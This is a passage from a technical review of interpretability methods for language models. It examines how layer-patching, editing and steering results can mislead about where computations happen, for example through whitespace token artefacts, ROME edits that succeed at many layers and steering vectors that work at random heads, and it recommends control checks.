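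The scoring method can change a task's apparent depth even on a single benchmark. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from two models and tested them on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. When they scored the models by the probabilities of the answer options, removing the earliest layers did most of the damage. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers also did substantial damage.

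They concluded that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. But they scored the knowledge and retrieval tests by probability and the main reasoning tests by written answers, so the scoring could have caused much of the difference. One comparison avoids this problem because it scored both tasks by probability. In that comparison, removing middle layers hurt performance somewhat on maths questions and hardly at all on commonsense questions.

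### A difference of differences

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, examined this kind of inference on token-by-token predictions. They compared GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with solutions, with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The damage D from an intervention is the model's ordinary accuracy minus its accuracy under the intervention. Their measure subtracts one difference in damage from another:

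interaction = [D_early(maths) − D_early(prose)] − [D_late(maths) − D_late(prose)]

If maths were more fragile than the other task by the same amount at every depth, the two brackets would cancel. A positive value means that disturbing the early layers does more extra damage to maths than disturbing the late layers. The usual interpretation would be that the early layers specialise in maths.

"Early" and "late" are the first and last thirds of the network, for example layers 0–8 and 18–27 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. Within one of these bands, the researchers changed every layer's output h at every position to

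h′ = 0.8 · h + 0.2 · g

where g is the average output of that layer at the same position over all texts in the corpus. This blending is milder than removing the layers.

In the main test, the model's next-token prediction counted as correct if it matched the token three places ahead. For example, in "The answer is 9", the space before the 9 is a separate token, so the prediction made after "The" would count as correct only if it was that space. This is an odd test, since the models learned to predict the next token.

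### A space as the default prediction

With 300 texts from each corpus, the interaction was positive in all three models. The researchers then calculated the interaction separately for each type of target (the token the model had to predict).

| Interaction | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.52 | +0.82 | +0.72 |
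| Content words only | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| All targets except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

Numbers, punctuation and function words such as "the" also had negative values in every model. The entire positive effect therefore came from whitespace, which made up 8.1 to 9.5% of the targets in GSM8K and 2.5 to 2.8% in Wikitext.

The cause was an increase in accuracy on whitespace targets. In GSM8K, the unaltered models predicted only about 2% of these targets correctly. Blending the late layers raised this to between 79% and 95%, which counts as large negative damage. In Wikitext, whitespace accuracy changed by at most 16 points.

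After the late blending, a single space was the models' top prediction at 70 to 91% of all positions in GSM8K. They predicted it about as often where the target was something else, so they had not become better at finding spaces. The prediction was often correct because a space is the most common target in GSM8K. In Qwen, the late layers contributed +0.62 to the whitespace interaction and the early layers −0.10. The apparent early-layer specialisation in maths came from a side effect of disturbing the late layers.

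The negative values in the last row are not good evidence for the opposite specialisation either. In Wikitext, the default after late blending was a comma or the word "and", depending on the model. A default comma would raise accuracy on punctuation in Wikitext and lower the interaction, which may be why the punctuation value in Llama was as low as −0.20.

### How the mixture can reverse the sign

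The proportions of different token types in a corpus are its target-token mixture. A toy example with only two types shows how the mixture can reverse the sign of the interaction. Suppose that late blending raises accuracy on spaces by 0.50 in both corpora:

| | Share of maths / prose | Early damage, maths / prose | Late damage, maths / prose | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces | 10% / 2% | 0 / 0 | −0.50 / −0.50 | 0 |
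| Words | 90% / 98% | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.10 | −0.02 |
| All tokens | 100% / 100% | 0.027 / 0.049 | 0.040 / 0.088 | +0.026 |

Neither type has a positive interaction, but the total is positive because the gain on spaces has five times as much weight in maths as in prose. If both corpora had the same mixture of types, the total would be zero or negative.

Unequal mixtures were not the main source of the effect in the real data. When Li and colleagues applied GSM8K's mixture to both corpora, the interaction was still +0.021 in Qwen, +0.051 in Llama and +0.045 in Gemma. Unlike in the toy example, the whitespace interaction itself was large, because a space became the default only in the maths texts.

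The mixture determines whether this one effect outweighs the negative effects on all other tokens. Based on the first table, the effect is large enough once whitespace exceeds roughly 5% of the targets in Qwen, 4% in Llama and 2% in Gemma. GSM8K is above all three thresholds, and Wikitext is above only Gemma's. This explains why applying Wikitext's mixture to both corpora made the interaction negative in Qwen and Llama (−0.012 in each) but left it positive in Gemma (+0.007).

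The data probably also influenced which token became the default, because the researchers blended each text towards the average of its own corpus. They could test this by blending both corpora towards one common average. Spelling out the numbers in the maths solutions would be another useful control, because it would remove most of the separate space tokens without changing the mathematics.

Token types can also differ in depth without any intervention. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used trained probes to translate each layer's state into a next-token prediction. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, when the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that word first became the top candidate around layer 5 on average. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, this happened closer to layer 20. A corpus with more function words could therefore seem to need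 fewer layers than another corpus that requires the same kind of reasoning.

### Why replication did not help

Li and colleagues repeated the whitespace test in five models, adding Gemma 2 9B and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. The whitespace interaction was between +0.51 and +0.80 in all five. In the three main models, it was also positive in every quarter of the text and at least 17 tokens away from the final answer. The interaction over all targets was also positive in three base models, which had no instruction training.

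Such consistent results across models make it unlikely that the finding is an accident of one model. But every model read the same maths solutions, in which lone spaces are common targets, so the finding could still be an artefact of that data. A researcher would have to vary the data to rule this out.

Differences between tokenizers can cause the reverse problem, in which models seem to differ because they predict different tokens for the same text. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) compared models that write a number as one token with models that write it digit by digit. At layer 3, probes could read all three digits of a result in the first group, but in the second group they could read mainly the first digit to be written. The first group has to produce the whole number at once, which could explain this result even if those models don't do arithmetic earlier. The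 study also reviewed 120 papers and found that 83 compared models of both kinds without mentioning or controlling for the difference in tokenization.

### Predicting the problem from the tokenizer

Li and colleagues also developed a screen that estimates the risk for a pair of corpora before anyone runs a model. It uses the tokenizer to compare how often whitespace is a target, the average token length in characters, and the distribution of token types. A pair is high-risk if the first corpus has at least 4.5 percentage points more whitespace targets, its tokens are on average at least half a character shorter, and the type distributions differ enough. A pair is low-risk if the gaps in whitespace and token length are both small.

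The researchers fixed these rules using three pairs of corpora, then tested five other pairs rated high or low, each on three models. All 15 results fell in the predicted range for how strongly the effect would be concentrated on whitespace. Across all the high- and medium-risk pairs, including GSM8K and Wikitext, all 14 positive results became negative when the researchers excluded whitespace. Among the remaining pairs, only 2 of 10 positive results became negative.

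The 15 successes are weaker evidence than 15 independent successes would be, because the three models tend to agree on any given pair. Both high-risk test pairs also included GSM8K, which the researchers had already used to set the rules. They describe the test as exploratory because they set the limits of the predicted ranges after seeing the first results. Source code needs separate treatment because its whitespace is mostly line breaks and indentation that are part of the program's structure. A low rating also doesn't guarantee that a depth effect is real, because the screen tests for only one kind of artefact.

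### A smaller effect on content words

A second effect appeared in ordinary next-token prediction when each text's states were blended with those of another text from the same corpus instead of with the average. The interaction for content words was between +0.009 and +0.015 in five models, and every confidence interval was above zero.

Content words are meaningful words such as nouns and verbs, so this looks more like a real difference between tasks. But the unaltered models already predicted 61 to 88% of these words correctly in GSM8K and only 31 to 43% in Wikitext, which left more correct predictions to lose in maths. Suppose that early blending destroys 93% of correct predictions and late blending 90%, in both corpora. With Qwen2.5-7B's accuracies of 0.88 and 0.39, the interaction would be

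0.03 · 0.88 − 0.03 · 0.39 ≈ +0.015

although each band does the same proportional damage in both corpora. To remove this effect, Li and colleagues separated the words the model had predicted correctly from the others and gave both groups the same weight in each corpus. The interaction then fell to between −0.003 and +0.003, and no interval excluded zero.

This does not explain everything, because a positive interaction of about +0.011 remained among the words Llama had predicted correctly. A positive effect on numbers also remained in Llama and Gemma after the same correction.

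### How far the result extends

The whitespace artefact depends heavily on how the texts are blended and how predictions are scored. Blending texts with each other instead of with the average nearly eliminated it. Blending with the average but scoring ordinary next-token predictions gave a positive whitespace interaction in Llama and Gemma but −0.15 in Qwen. In Gemma, with text-to-text blending and next-token scoring, the interaction over all targets also changed sign with the strength of the blending. It was +0.024 at 5%, −0.053 at 10% and +0.021 at 15%.

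The study therefore shows that the choice of data can produce a consistent depth effect. It doesn't show how often this has happened in published work, and it doesn't reanalyse any earlier claim of specialisation. The maths results from Nepal and colleagues, for instance, come from complete answers, so the whitespace argument doesn't directly apply to them.

### Changing only the wording

A depth result can also change when the task stays the same and only the surrounding prompt differs. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B on two groups of multiple-choice questions about rules, one on how binding a rule was and the other on who held authority. Yoo patched the residual stream at one layer and token position at a time. A location passed only if its average recovery was clearly above that of random locations.

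For the questions about binding force, Yoo compared three versions of the prompt:

| Prompt wrapper | Answer order | Layers that passed at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Original | 7 and 8 |
| Direct | Swapped | 7, 8 and 10 |
| Analyst | Original | None |

With the direct wrapper and the original order, average recovery was 0.20 at layer 7 and 0.14 at layer 8, both above the threshold of 0.09. In that version, no location passed for the questions about authority. Yoo interprets the layers that passed as a prompt-sensitive signal related to reading out the answer, not as a stable mechanism for understanding policy.

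That interpretation is suitably cautious, but the test used only six pairs of prompts for each group of questions. The 95% interval for layer 7 ran from 0.03 to 0.40, so the original finding was already fragile. A larger sample might show a weaker effect with the analyst wrapper, or that the effect with the direct wrapper was partly due to chance.

Larger experiments indicate that wording does affect results, but how much varies between tasks and models. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced the circuits GPT-2 Small uses to make a verb agree with its subject, using 1,000 prompts built from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no connections in common between groups. An average over all the prompts could therefore describe a circuit that the model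 doesn't use for any of them.

On the name task described earlier, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order in which the names appeared, while Pythia's depended more on the surface wording. By contrast, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording a rating instruction changed the circuit about as much as sampling new examples did. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions shared 75% of their connections, while the circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65 to 70%.

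## Does successful editing or steering confirm where a computation happens?

Researchers often follow up a layer localization result by trying to control the model at that layer. They add a vector to the residual stream (steering) or change some of the weights (editing). If the behaviour changes as intended, they take this as confirmation that the model computes the behaviour at that layer.

The original toy model is a counterexample. In the corrupted run, the final position holds 0 until attention in layer 4 adds −1. If we add 2 to that position after layer 1, layer 4 lowers the total to 1, the clean score. Adding 2 at any other depth gives the same result. Patching the final position after layer 1 had no effect, but a steering vector can supply a signal there before the model has produced one.

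Editing can also succeed in the wrong layer. Suppose we change the weights of layer 2's MLP, which did nothing before the edit, so that it adds 2 whenever the source position holds −1. The source then holds 1, layer 4 copies it, and the score is 1. The edit works because the MLP has access to the fact and a later layer reads what it adds.

A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that the computation happens where the intervention was made. It could still be good evidence if interventions rarely worked in the wrong place, so it matters how often they do.

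### Editing facts in layers that tracing did not pick

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLPs to edit. Their editing method, ROME, changes the matrix W through which an MLP writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + a·bᵀ

ROME makes a rank-one edit to an MLP's output weights, changing W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. Let k be the MLP's hidden activations at the last token of the subject's name. ROME sets b so that bᵀk = 1, which changes the MLP's output at that token from Wk to Wk + a, and so that the edit affects other inputs as little as possible. It sets a so that the model gives the new answer.

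In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where such edits succeed. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, and traced each one by restoring five MLPs at a time. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer, such as Sweden instead of Spain for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. They tried this at nine layers between the first and the last. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

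Success averaged more than 96% at every tested layer except the last. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly *harder* to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Regressions over all facts and layers gave the following results:

| Predictor of edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
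| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The contrast in the table is smaller than it looks. Edits nearly always worked outside the last layer, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failures at layer 28. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is the task most similar to tracing.

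They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Where a model carries information and where one can best change it are different questions, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they warn that a successful edit may add no support to a localization claim.

### Random heads that work as well as selected ones

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (ICLR blog track, 2025) compares edits at selected sites with edits at random ones. It follows an earlier method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It adds a vector at each of these heads, based on the average difference between true and false answers.

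The 16 selected heads gave much better results than 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), judged by how truthful and informative the model's answers were, but this comparison may not confirm the localization. The method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vectors. A head where the probe does badly will also tend to get a noisy vector, so the random heads may have done worse because their vectors were poor.

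The study therefore trained the best edit it could find for each set of heads. Edits at the selected heads now worked about as well as training the attention output weights of the whole model, but edits at random heads often did too. The study then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked equally well, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

These numbers give a rough idea of how strong the evidence from a successful edit is. If an edit is certain to work at the head responsible for truthfulness and also works at 5 in 24 other heads, a success at a head chosen in advance multiplies the odds that this head is the responsible one by 24/5, or 4.8. With only 24 heads tested, the true factor could plausibly be from about 2 to 14. For sets of 16 heads, where random choices often succeed, the factor is much closer to 1.

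However, the single-head edits were not fully local. Training restricted which head an edit could write through, but the edit's strength could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage when the model was scored on the probabilities it assigned to fixed answers instead of the text it wrote. So these heads may have some special connection to truthfulness, but successful steering is not good evidence of one.

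### A patch that opens an unused path

Even a patch that uses only values from real runs can produce an effect through a path the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patches that change the activation vector only along a single direction.

Their example is a small network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

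hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first also holds x but is *disconnected*, since the output ignores it. The second is *dormant*: it would affect the output, but it is always 0. Let x be 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and patch along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units:

1. The clean vector (1, 0, 1) has a component of 1/√2 along u, and the corrupted vector (−1, 0, −1) has −1/√2.
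2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 · u = (1, 1, 0) to the corrupted vector.
3. The patched vector is (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 · 1 − 1 = 1.

Recovery is complete, but the unit that normally carries the signal still holds the corrupted value. Patching either unit alone does not change the output, because the output does not depend on the first unit and the second is 0 in both runs. The combined patch uses the difference between the runs in the first unit to switch on the second.

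Real MLPs have plenty of room for this. Their hidden vectors are typically four times as long as the residual stream vectors they write to, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. The 2024 conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues, tested the MLP of layer 8 in GPT-2 Small on the task in which John gives something to Mary. The researchers trained one direction to carry the order of the two names, and a second one in the residual stream after the same layer:

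| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference, MLP | Reduction in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and replacing the whole hidden vector slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. The researchers also found a more effective direction at the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers. That MLP could not have learned anything about names, so a successful patch there doesn't show that the layer performs the computation.

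Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLPs between a component that writes a signal and a later one that reads it. They therefore recommend training directions in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the patch.

They also prove that a rank-one fact edit can reproduce the effect of a patch on an MLP's output. Patching the MLP from fact B into fact A along a direction v changes its output by ((k_B − k_A)·v) Wv, where k_A and k_B are its hidden activations for the two subjects. Changing W to W + abᵀ adds exactly this vector if a is the vector and bᵀk_A = 1. In GPT-2 XL, patching along directions trained on 40 pairs of facts often changed the answer, although replacing the MLP's whole hidden vector had almost no effect. The corresponding edits gave nearly the same results. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in so many layers. The MLP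 needs only to distinguish the subject from others and to write a vector that later layers can use.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that term. They regard these effects as discoveries about how networks represent information, and they argue that the test for an illusion would also reject good explanations. For example, the third unit in the small network carries the signal, but when they remove the disconnected part of that unit's direction, only 20% of the effect remains.

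That figure depends on whether the vector is rescaled. What remains of the direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than 1, and the reply patches with it at that length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length restores the whole effect. However, rescaling also restores the whole effect for the supposedly illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of the effect, more than the genuine one. The test therefore cannot separate the two in this network, which supports the reply's conclusion but not its arithmetic. Makelov and colleagues also say that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units swaps the roles of the two directions.

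The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP patch reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. The factual experiment trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so it would probably not work on others. The conference version, which shares an author (Geiger) with the reply, notes that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

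The two sides mostly agree about location. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, patching along a trained direction succeeded in about 70% of cases in the residual stream after layer 8, but in only 4% at the MLP. They attribute most of the added information to attention. Whatever one calls the MLP effect, it shows what the network could do with an unusual input to a matrix in the MLP, not what the MLP contributes in an ordinary run.

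### Same depth, different response to steering

Steering can also fail at a layer that localization identifies. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied errors in which a model writes the wrong sign, plus or minus, while calculating a determinant or an integral. They decoded the residual stream after each layer and recorded the layer where the written sign's lead over the correct one was largest. In 70 to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task, that layer was in the last quarter of the network.

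They then tried to remove wrong minus signs. Their sign direction is the difference between the output weights for "−" and "+", so moving a late state along it changes the sign's score almost directly. At two late layers, they subtracted three times the component of the MLP's output along this direction. On new cases, this changed the sign in anywhere from 4 to 93% of errors. These are the results for determinants, with the earlier cases included where available:

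| Model | Errors with a late peak | Average change in the minus sign's lead (logits) | Signs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | −6.2 | 39% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | −7.8 | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | −4.5 | 35% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | −0.7 | 34% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | −8.8 | 3% |

Before testing the new cases, the researchers predicted that Phi-4 would resist the intervention. They write that the intervention had almost no causal effect on this model, but it moved Phi-4's scores more than any other model's, so by that measure Phi-4 was highly steerable. The scores rarely changed sign because the median lead was 17.8 logits before the intervention.

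Phi-4 also looks well localized only when judged by the depth of the peak, which reflects the combined output of all layers up to that point. Removing the sign component from the late MLPs the researchers had identified lowered the lead on new determinant errors by 0.19 logits, while removing it from random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 2.70. Credit was spread over about 15 layers, so the peak did not identify a small group responsible for the computation. The study shows convincingly that a late peak doesn't predict whether steering will change the answer, but it is weaker evidence that steering fails where a computation is truly localized.

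Its controls are better than those of most steering studies. A random direction of matched size changed only 1 of 923 signs, so the effect depends on the direction. The comparison between layers is less informative because the dose is a multiple of what each layer writes along the sign direction, so a layer that writes little along it gets only a short vector. In Llama, doubling the dose needed to remove the component lowered the lead by 1.83 logits at layer 79 and by 0.02 at layer 50. Scaling the dose this way is a reasonable test of what the layers contribute, but it doesn't show whether a vector as long as the one used at layer 79 would work at layer 50.

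The intervention also turned 131 of 138 *correct* minus signs in Llama's determinants into plus signs, while leaving all 72 correct plus signs alone. So the direction represents a minus sign, not a mistake. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) built a steering vector in Gemma-3-4B to favor correct answers, but the vector favored incorrect ones when the model already gave those more probability. A successful steering test therefore doesn't necessarily confirm that a direction represents what its label says.

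### Steering neutral prompts towards good news

Successful steering at layer L shows that, at a given strength, the layers after L turn a particular vector into a particular change in the output. That may be enough for someone who wants to control the model. Comparing the vector with random directions can also show that the effect is specific to that vector. A scan over layers shows where the intervention works best, but that may simply be the layer where adding the vector produces the strongest response in later layers.

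In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering became more effective with depth and worked when the concept was aligned with the model's output weights. The useful layers also vary between concepts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that testing one fixed layer can make steering seem unreliable even when it works well at other layers. Failure to steer at one layer is therefore no more decisive than success in showing where a computation happens.

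*Negative Before Positive*, the study that reported early layers for bad news and later ones for good news, used steering to support its patching results. At the median peak layer for good news, it calculated the average difference between the last token's vectors for good and neutral news. It scaled this difference to length 10 and added it to the last token's vector in 50 neutral prompts, such as one about borrowing a library book. The score moved towards positive words in 100% of prompts in two models and 92% in the third, by 4.43, 3.07 and 1.13 points on average. The study concludes that these layers encode good and bad news as a direction one can manipulate.

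The paper reports no results for the same test at other layers. If steering worked just as well five layers earlier or later, the high percentages would not support the choice of layer. A fair scan would extract a new direction at each layer and use vectors of equal length. It should also repeat the test with each vector's length set to a fixed fraction of the typical residual stream vector's length at that layer.

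The study also has no comparison with random directions of length 10. All 50 prompts received the same vector, so the percentages are weaker evidence than they would be if each prompt were an independent trial. If each random vector changed the score by its own small, fixed amount in every prompt, about half of them would raise the score in 100% of prompts. A better test would try at least a hundred random directions at the chosen layer and compare their average changes with the reported 4.43, 3.07 and 1.13.

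Steering with the bad-news direction from the early layers should have lowered the score. Instead, it strongly raised the score in Llama and had a weak effect in the two Qwen models. The study nevertheless describes the early signal as "predictably steerable". These results don't rule out early processing of bad news. In those layers, the information may still be at the words that describe the news, so a direction taken from the last token could reflect some other difference between the prompts.

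## Which checks show that a layer contributes something of its own?

Patching and steering can both succeed in a layer that contributes nothing. To show that a layer does work of its own, a researcher has to rule out the other explanations one at a time. It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, because a bug in the code would spoil all the others:

1. Test the patching code on cases where the correct result is known.
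2. Check whether other donors, random changes or other layers have the same effect.
3. Separate what the layer adds from what it receives.
4. If the claim is about where an ability is stored, exchange weights instead of activations.

Steps 2 to 4 should use prompts that played no part in choosing the layer.

### Tests with a known result

Replacing activations with their own saved values from the same run should change nothing. If our code saved the toy model's corrupted state after layer 3 but wrote it back after layer 4, it would erase the number that layer 4 had copied, and the score would move from −1 to 0. When Khan and colleagues ran this test on Laya, the difference was 0.0. They also compared their modified code with the ordinary model on 48 questions, and the outputs differed by at most 0.00006.

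A patch that never takes effect would pass this test too. Replacing the whole layer state with the clean one catches that error, because recovery would be 0 when it must be 1. This replacement would also have exposed the misplaced states in Marín's StableLM-2 experiment. It cannot detect wrong labels, such as layer 12 being labeled "layer 13" throughout the code or two token positions being confused. The guaranteed values at the ends of single-position curves can reveal confused positions.

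The third test repeats the analysis on a model with the same architecture but random weights. This model has not learned the task, so learning cannot explain any pattern it shares with the trained model. For example, it would reproduce the flat line of full-position patching and the cut-off at layer 23 built into Gemma-4-E4B. The test does not rule out effects of training that are unrelated to the task, such as residual vectors that grow with depth. An untrained model's clean and corrupted scores may also be almost equal, which makes recovery unstable, so the change in the whole output distribution is a better score here.

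### Donors that should not work

Suppose that copying the last token's vector from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" makes the model output "Paris" when the copy is made at layer 20 or later. The prompt "The capital of France is" has the same answer but doesn't mention the tower. If copying the vector from that prompt works equally well, the vector probably already encodes the answer, and the patch is poor evidence about where the model looks up the tower's location.

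In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) used both same-answer donors and donors that require the same computation as the target prompt. Quirke tested an attention head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to select the operation when the model added or subtracted times. Removing a group of five heads led by this one lowered the log-probability of correct time answers by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for other tasks. Restoring the head's own output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. A probe could also decode task information from the selected heads.

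Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. A control donor prompt with the same computation as the target had no different operation to transfer, yet it raised this score by 1.338. Without that control, the 1.209 increase would have looked like a partial success. Quirke gives no confidence intervals, so the control's effect may not be the larger of the two, but the claim required the real donor's effect to be clearly larger.

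Quirke ran the full set of controls in about 8 of 15 model-task combinations, and no head transferred its computation cleanly. This doesn't prove that the models have no transferable state. In one check of the method, adding a known task vector raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode an explicit instruction.

Control donors can also support a claim. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied prompts where the model must continue a pattern such as ABA with arbitrary words. Given one example, Llama-3.1-8B was right 60% of the time. Patching a group of middle-stage heads from a ten-example prompt raised this to 83%, and a donor with the same pattern but entirely different words worked just as well. These heads therefore seem to carry the rule rather than the words. In Qwen3-4B, the donor with different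 words had only about half the effect, so its heads also carry something specific to the words.

### Random directions and random layers

A random change of equal length tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. This control is easy to beat in a space with thousands of dimensions, because a random direction in d dimensions captures on average only 1/d of a vector's squared length, about 0.02% for d = 4,096. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied directions that separate sentences expressing a concept, such as sentiment or urgency, from sentences that do not. Removing such a direction reduced the separation at the final layer by 66.3% on average, and removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. Because a random direction is expected to remove so little, Henry doesn't treat the ratio between the two reductions as a measure of effect size.

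*Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of how vision-language models compare images, uses a harder control. It draws random directions from the 256 principal components along which the activations vary most, so the random changes resemble differences that occur in the model.

Comparing an edit with random directions can also show that a failed test is uninformative. Khan and colleagues removed a probe's direction for option names from Laya's marker tokens, and the model followed the names exactly as often as before. But the edit changed the difference between the competing scores by only 0.11 on average, less than a random direction did (0.20). Both changes are small compared with the standard deviation of that difference across questions, which was 18. Khan and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about whether the model uses the direction.

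A claim about a particular layer also needs a comparison with other layers. Henry's method plots how clearly each layer separates the two kinds of sentences and divides the network into regions around the peaks of this curve. It then chooses the layer just after each region, or the model's final layer if the region extends to the end. Henry removed the concept's direction at the chosen layers and compared the result with removing the directions found in 30 or 50 randomly placed windows of the same width. The chosen layers beat the random windows in 169 of 221 combinations of model and concept. However, in three of the 13 models they did so for only 6 of 17 concepts, and most of the individual results were not statistically significant.

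Control windows should match the chosen layers in both number and depth, since late interventions leave fewer layers to compensate. In another of Henry's tests, the chosen layers did better than a control layer in 94.5% of 382 cases. But the control changed one layer per case, while the method changed 2.57 on average, many of them deeper in the network. When Henry used one control layer of similar depth for every chosen layer, the chosen layers did better in 53.3% of 493 cases, which is no better than chance. Henry withdrew the claim that the chosen layers work better than others at a similar depth.

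Testing fifty random windows requires fifty times as many runs as the original intervention. Even a layer that outperforms all of them may only pass on what earlier layers supplied.

### Isolating layer 4 in the toy model

In the original toy model, only layer 4 does anything. Full-position patching gives the same result at every layer, but four other tests identify layer 4.

| Test | Layer 4 | Any other layer |
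|---|---|---|
| Recovery after patching the whole state | 1 | 1 |
| Increment: rise in recovery at the final position since the previous layer | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery after patching only the layer's attention output | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery when only this layer's attention reads the clean source | 1 | 0 |
| Score of the clean run when the final position cannot attend to the source in this layer | 0 | 1 |

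The increment requires no further runs once the layer curve exists. It rules out the possibility that earlier layers had already brought everything to the final position. But it measures only what the layer reads from *other* positions, so it misses what an MLP computes from the final position's own vector.

For example, suppose the MLP of layer 5 triples the number at the final position, so that the clean score is 3 and the corrupted score is −3. If we patch that position after layer 4, the MLP triples the clean value of 1, and recovery is already complete. The increment at layer 5 is therefore 0, even though layer 5 triples the number.

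Patching component outputs shows what a layer itself contributes. In the clean run, the MLP of layer 5 adds 2. Putting that 2 into the corrupted run, where the final position holds −1, gives a score of 1 and a recovery of (1 + 3) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Testing every attention and MLP block takes two runs per layer for each pair of prompts, and testing every head takes many more (448 in Laya). But a component's clean output may still depend on computation in earlier layers.

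Path patching narrows this down by changing what one component passes to another while every other route keeps its original values. In the fourth row of the table, we give the clean source vector to the attention block of a single layer and let all the others read the corrupted one. This rules out that the effect took a different route. But if several routes are each enough, we have to block them together to see that the behaviour depends on them. The number of tests also grows quickly, and GPT-2 Small already has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

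An attention knockout stops one position from attending to another in one layer or a range of layers. The toy model's score falls to 0 rather than −1 because the knockout removes the fact without supplying the opposite one. In real models, several layers often read the same information, so researchers block a few layers at a time. In the toy model, blocking layers 2–4, 3–5 or 4–6 has the full effect, and layer 4 is the only layer in all three ranges.

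Knockouts take only one run per window and type of connection, and they test whether the behaviour depends on a connection. They cannot detect what a layer computes from the information it reads. Information can also bypass a blocked connection by passing through a third position. Attention weights must add up to 1, so blocking one token gives more weight to the others, and this alone may change the output. Blocking connections to unrelated tokens in the same layers is a useful control, although it may redistribute a different amount of attention. *Seen but Unsaid* also includes knockouts designed to preserve the amount of attention.

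### How Laya reads option names

Khan and colleagues combined patches and knockouts to find where Laya reads the names of its answer options. The clean run paired each name with its own description, and the corrupted run swapped the names. Recovery measures how much the patch restores the lead of the option with the correct description. They ranked components on questions about departments and topics, then tested them on questions about hardware failures and sentiment as well.

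| Tokens restored | Questions | Layer 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
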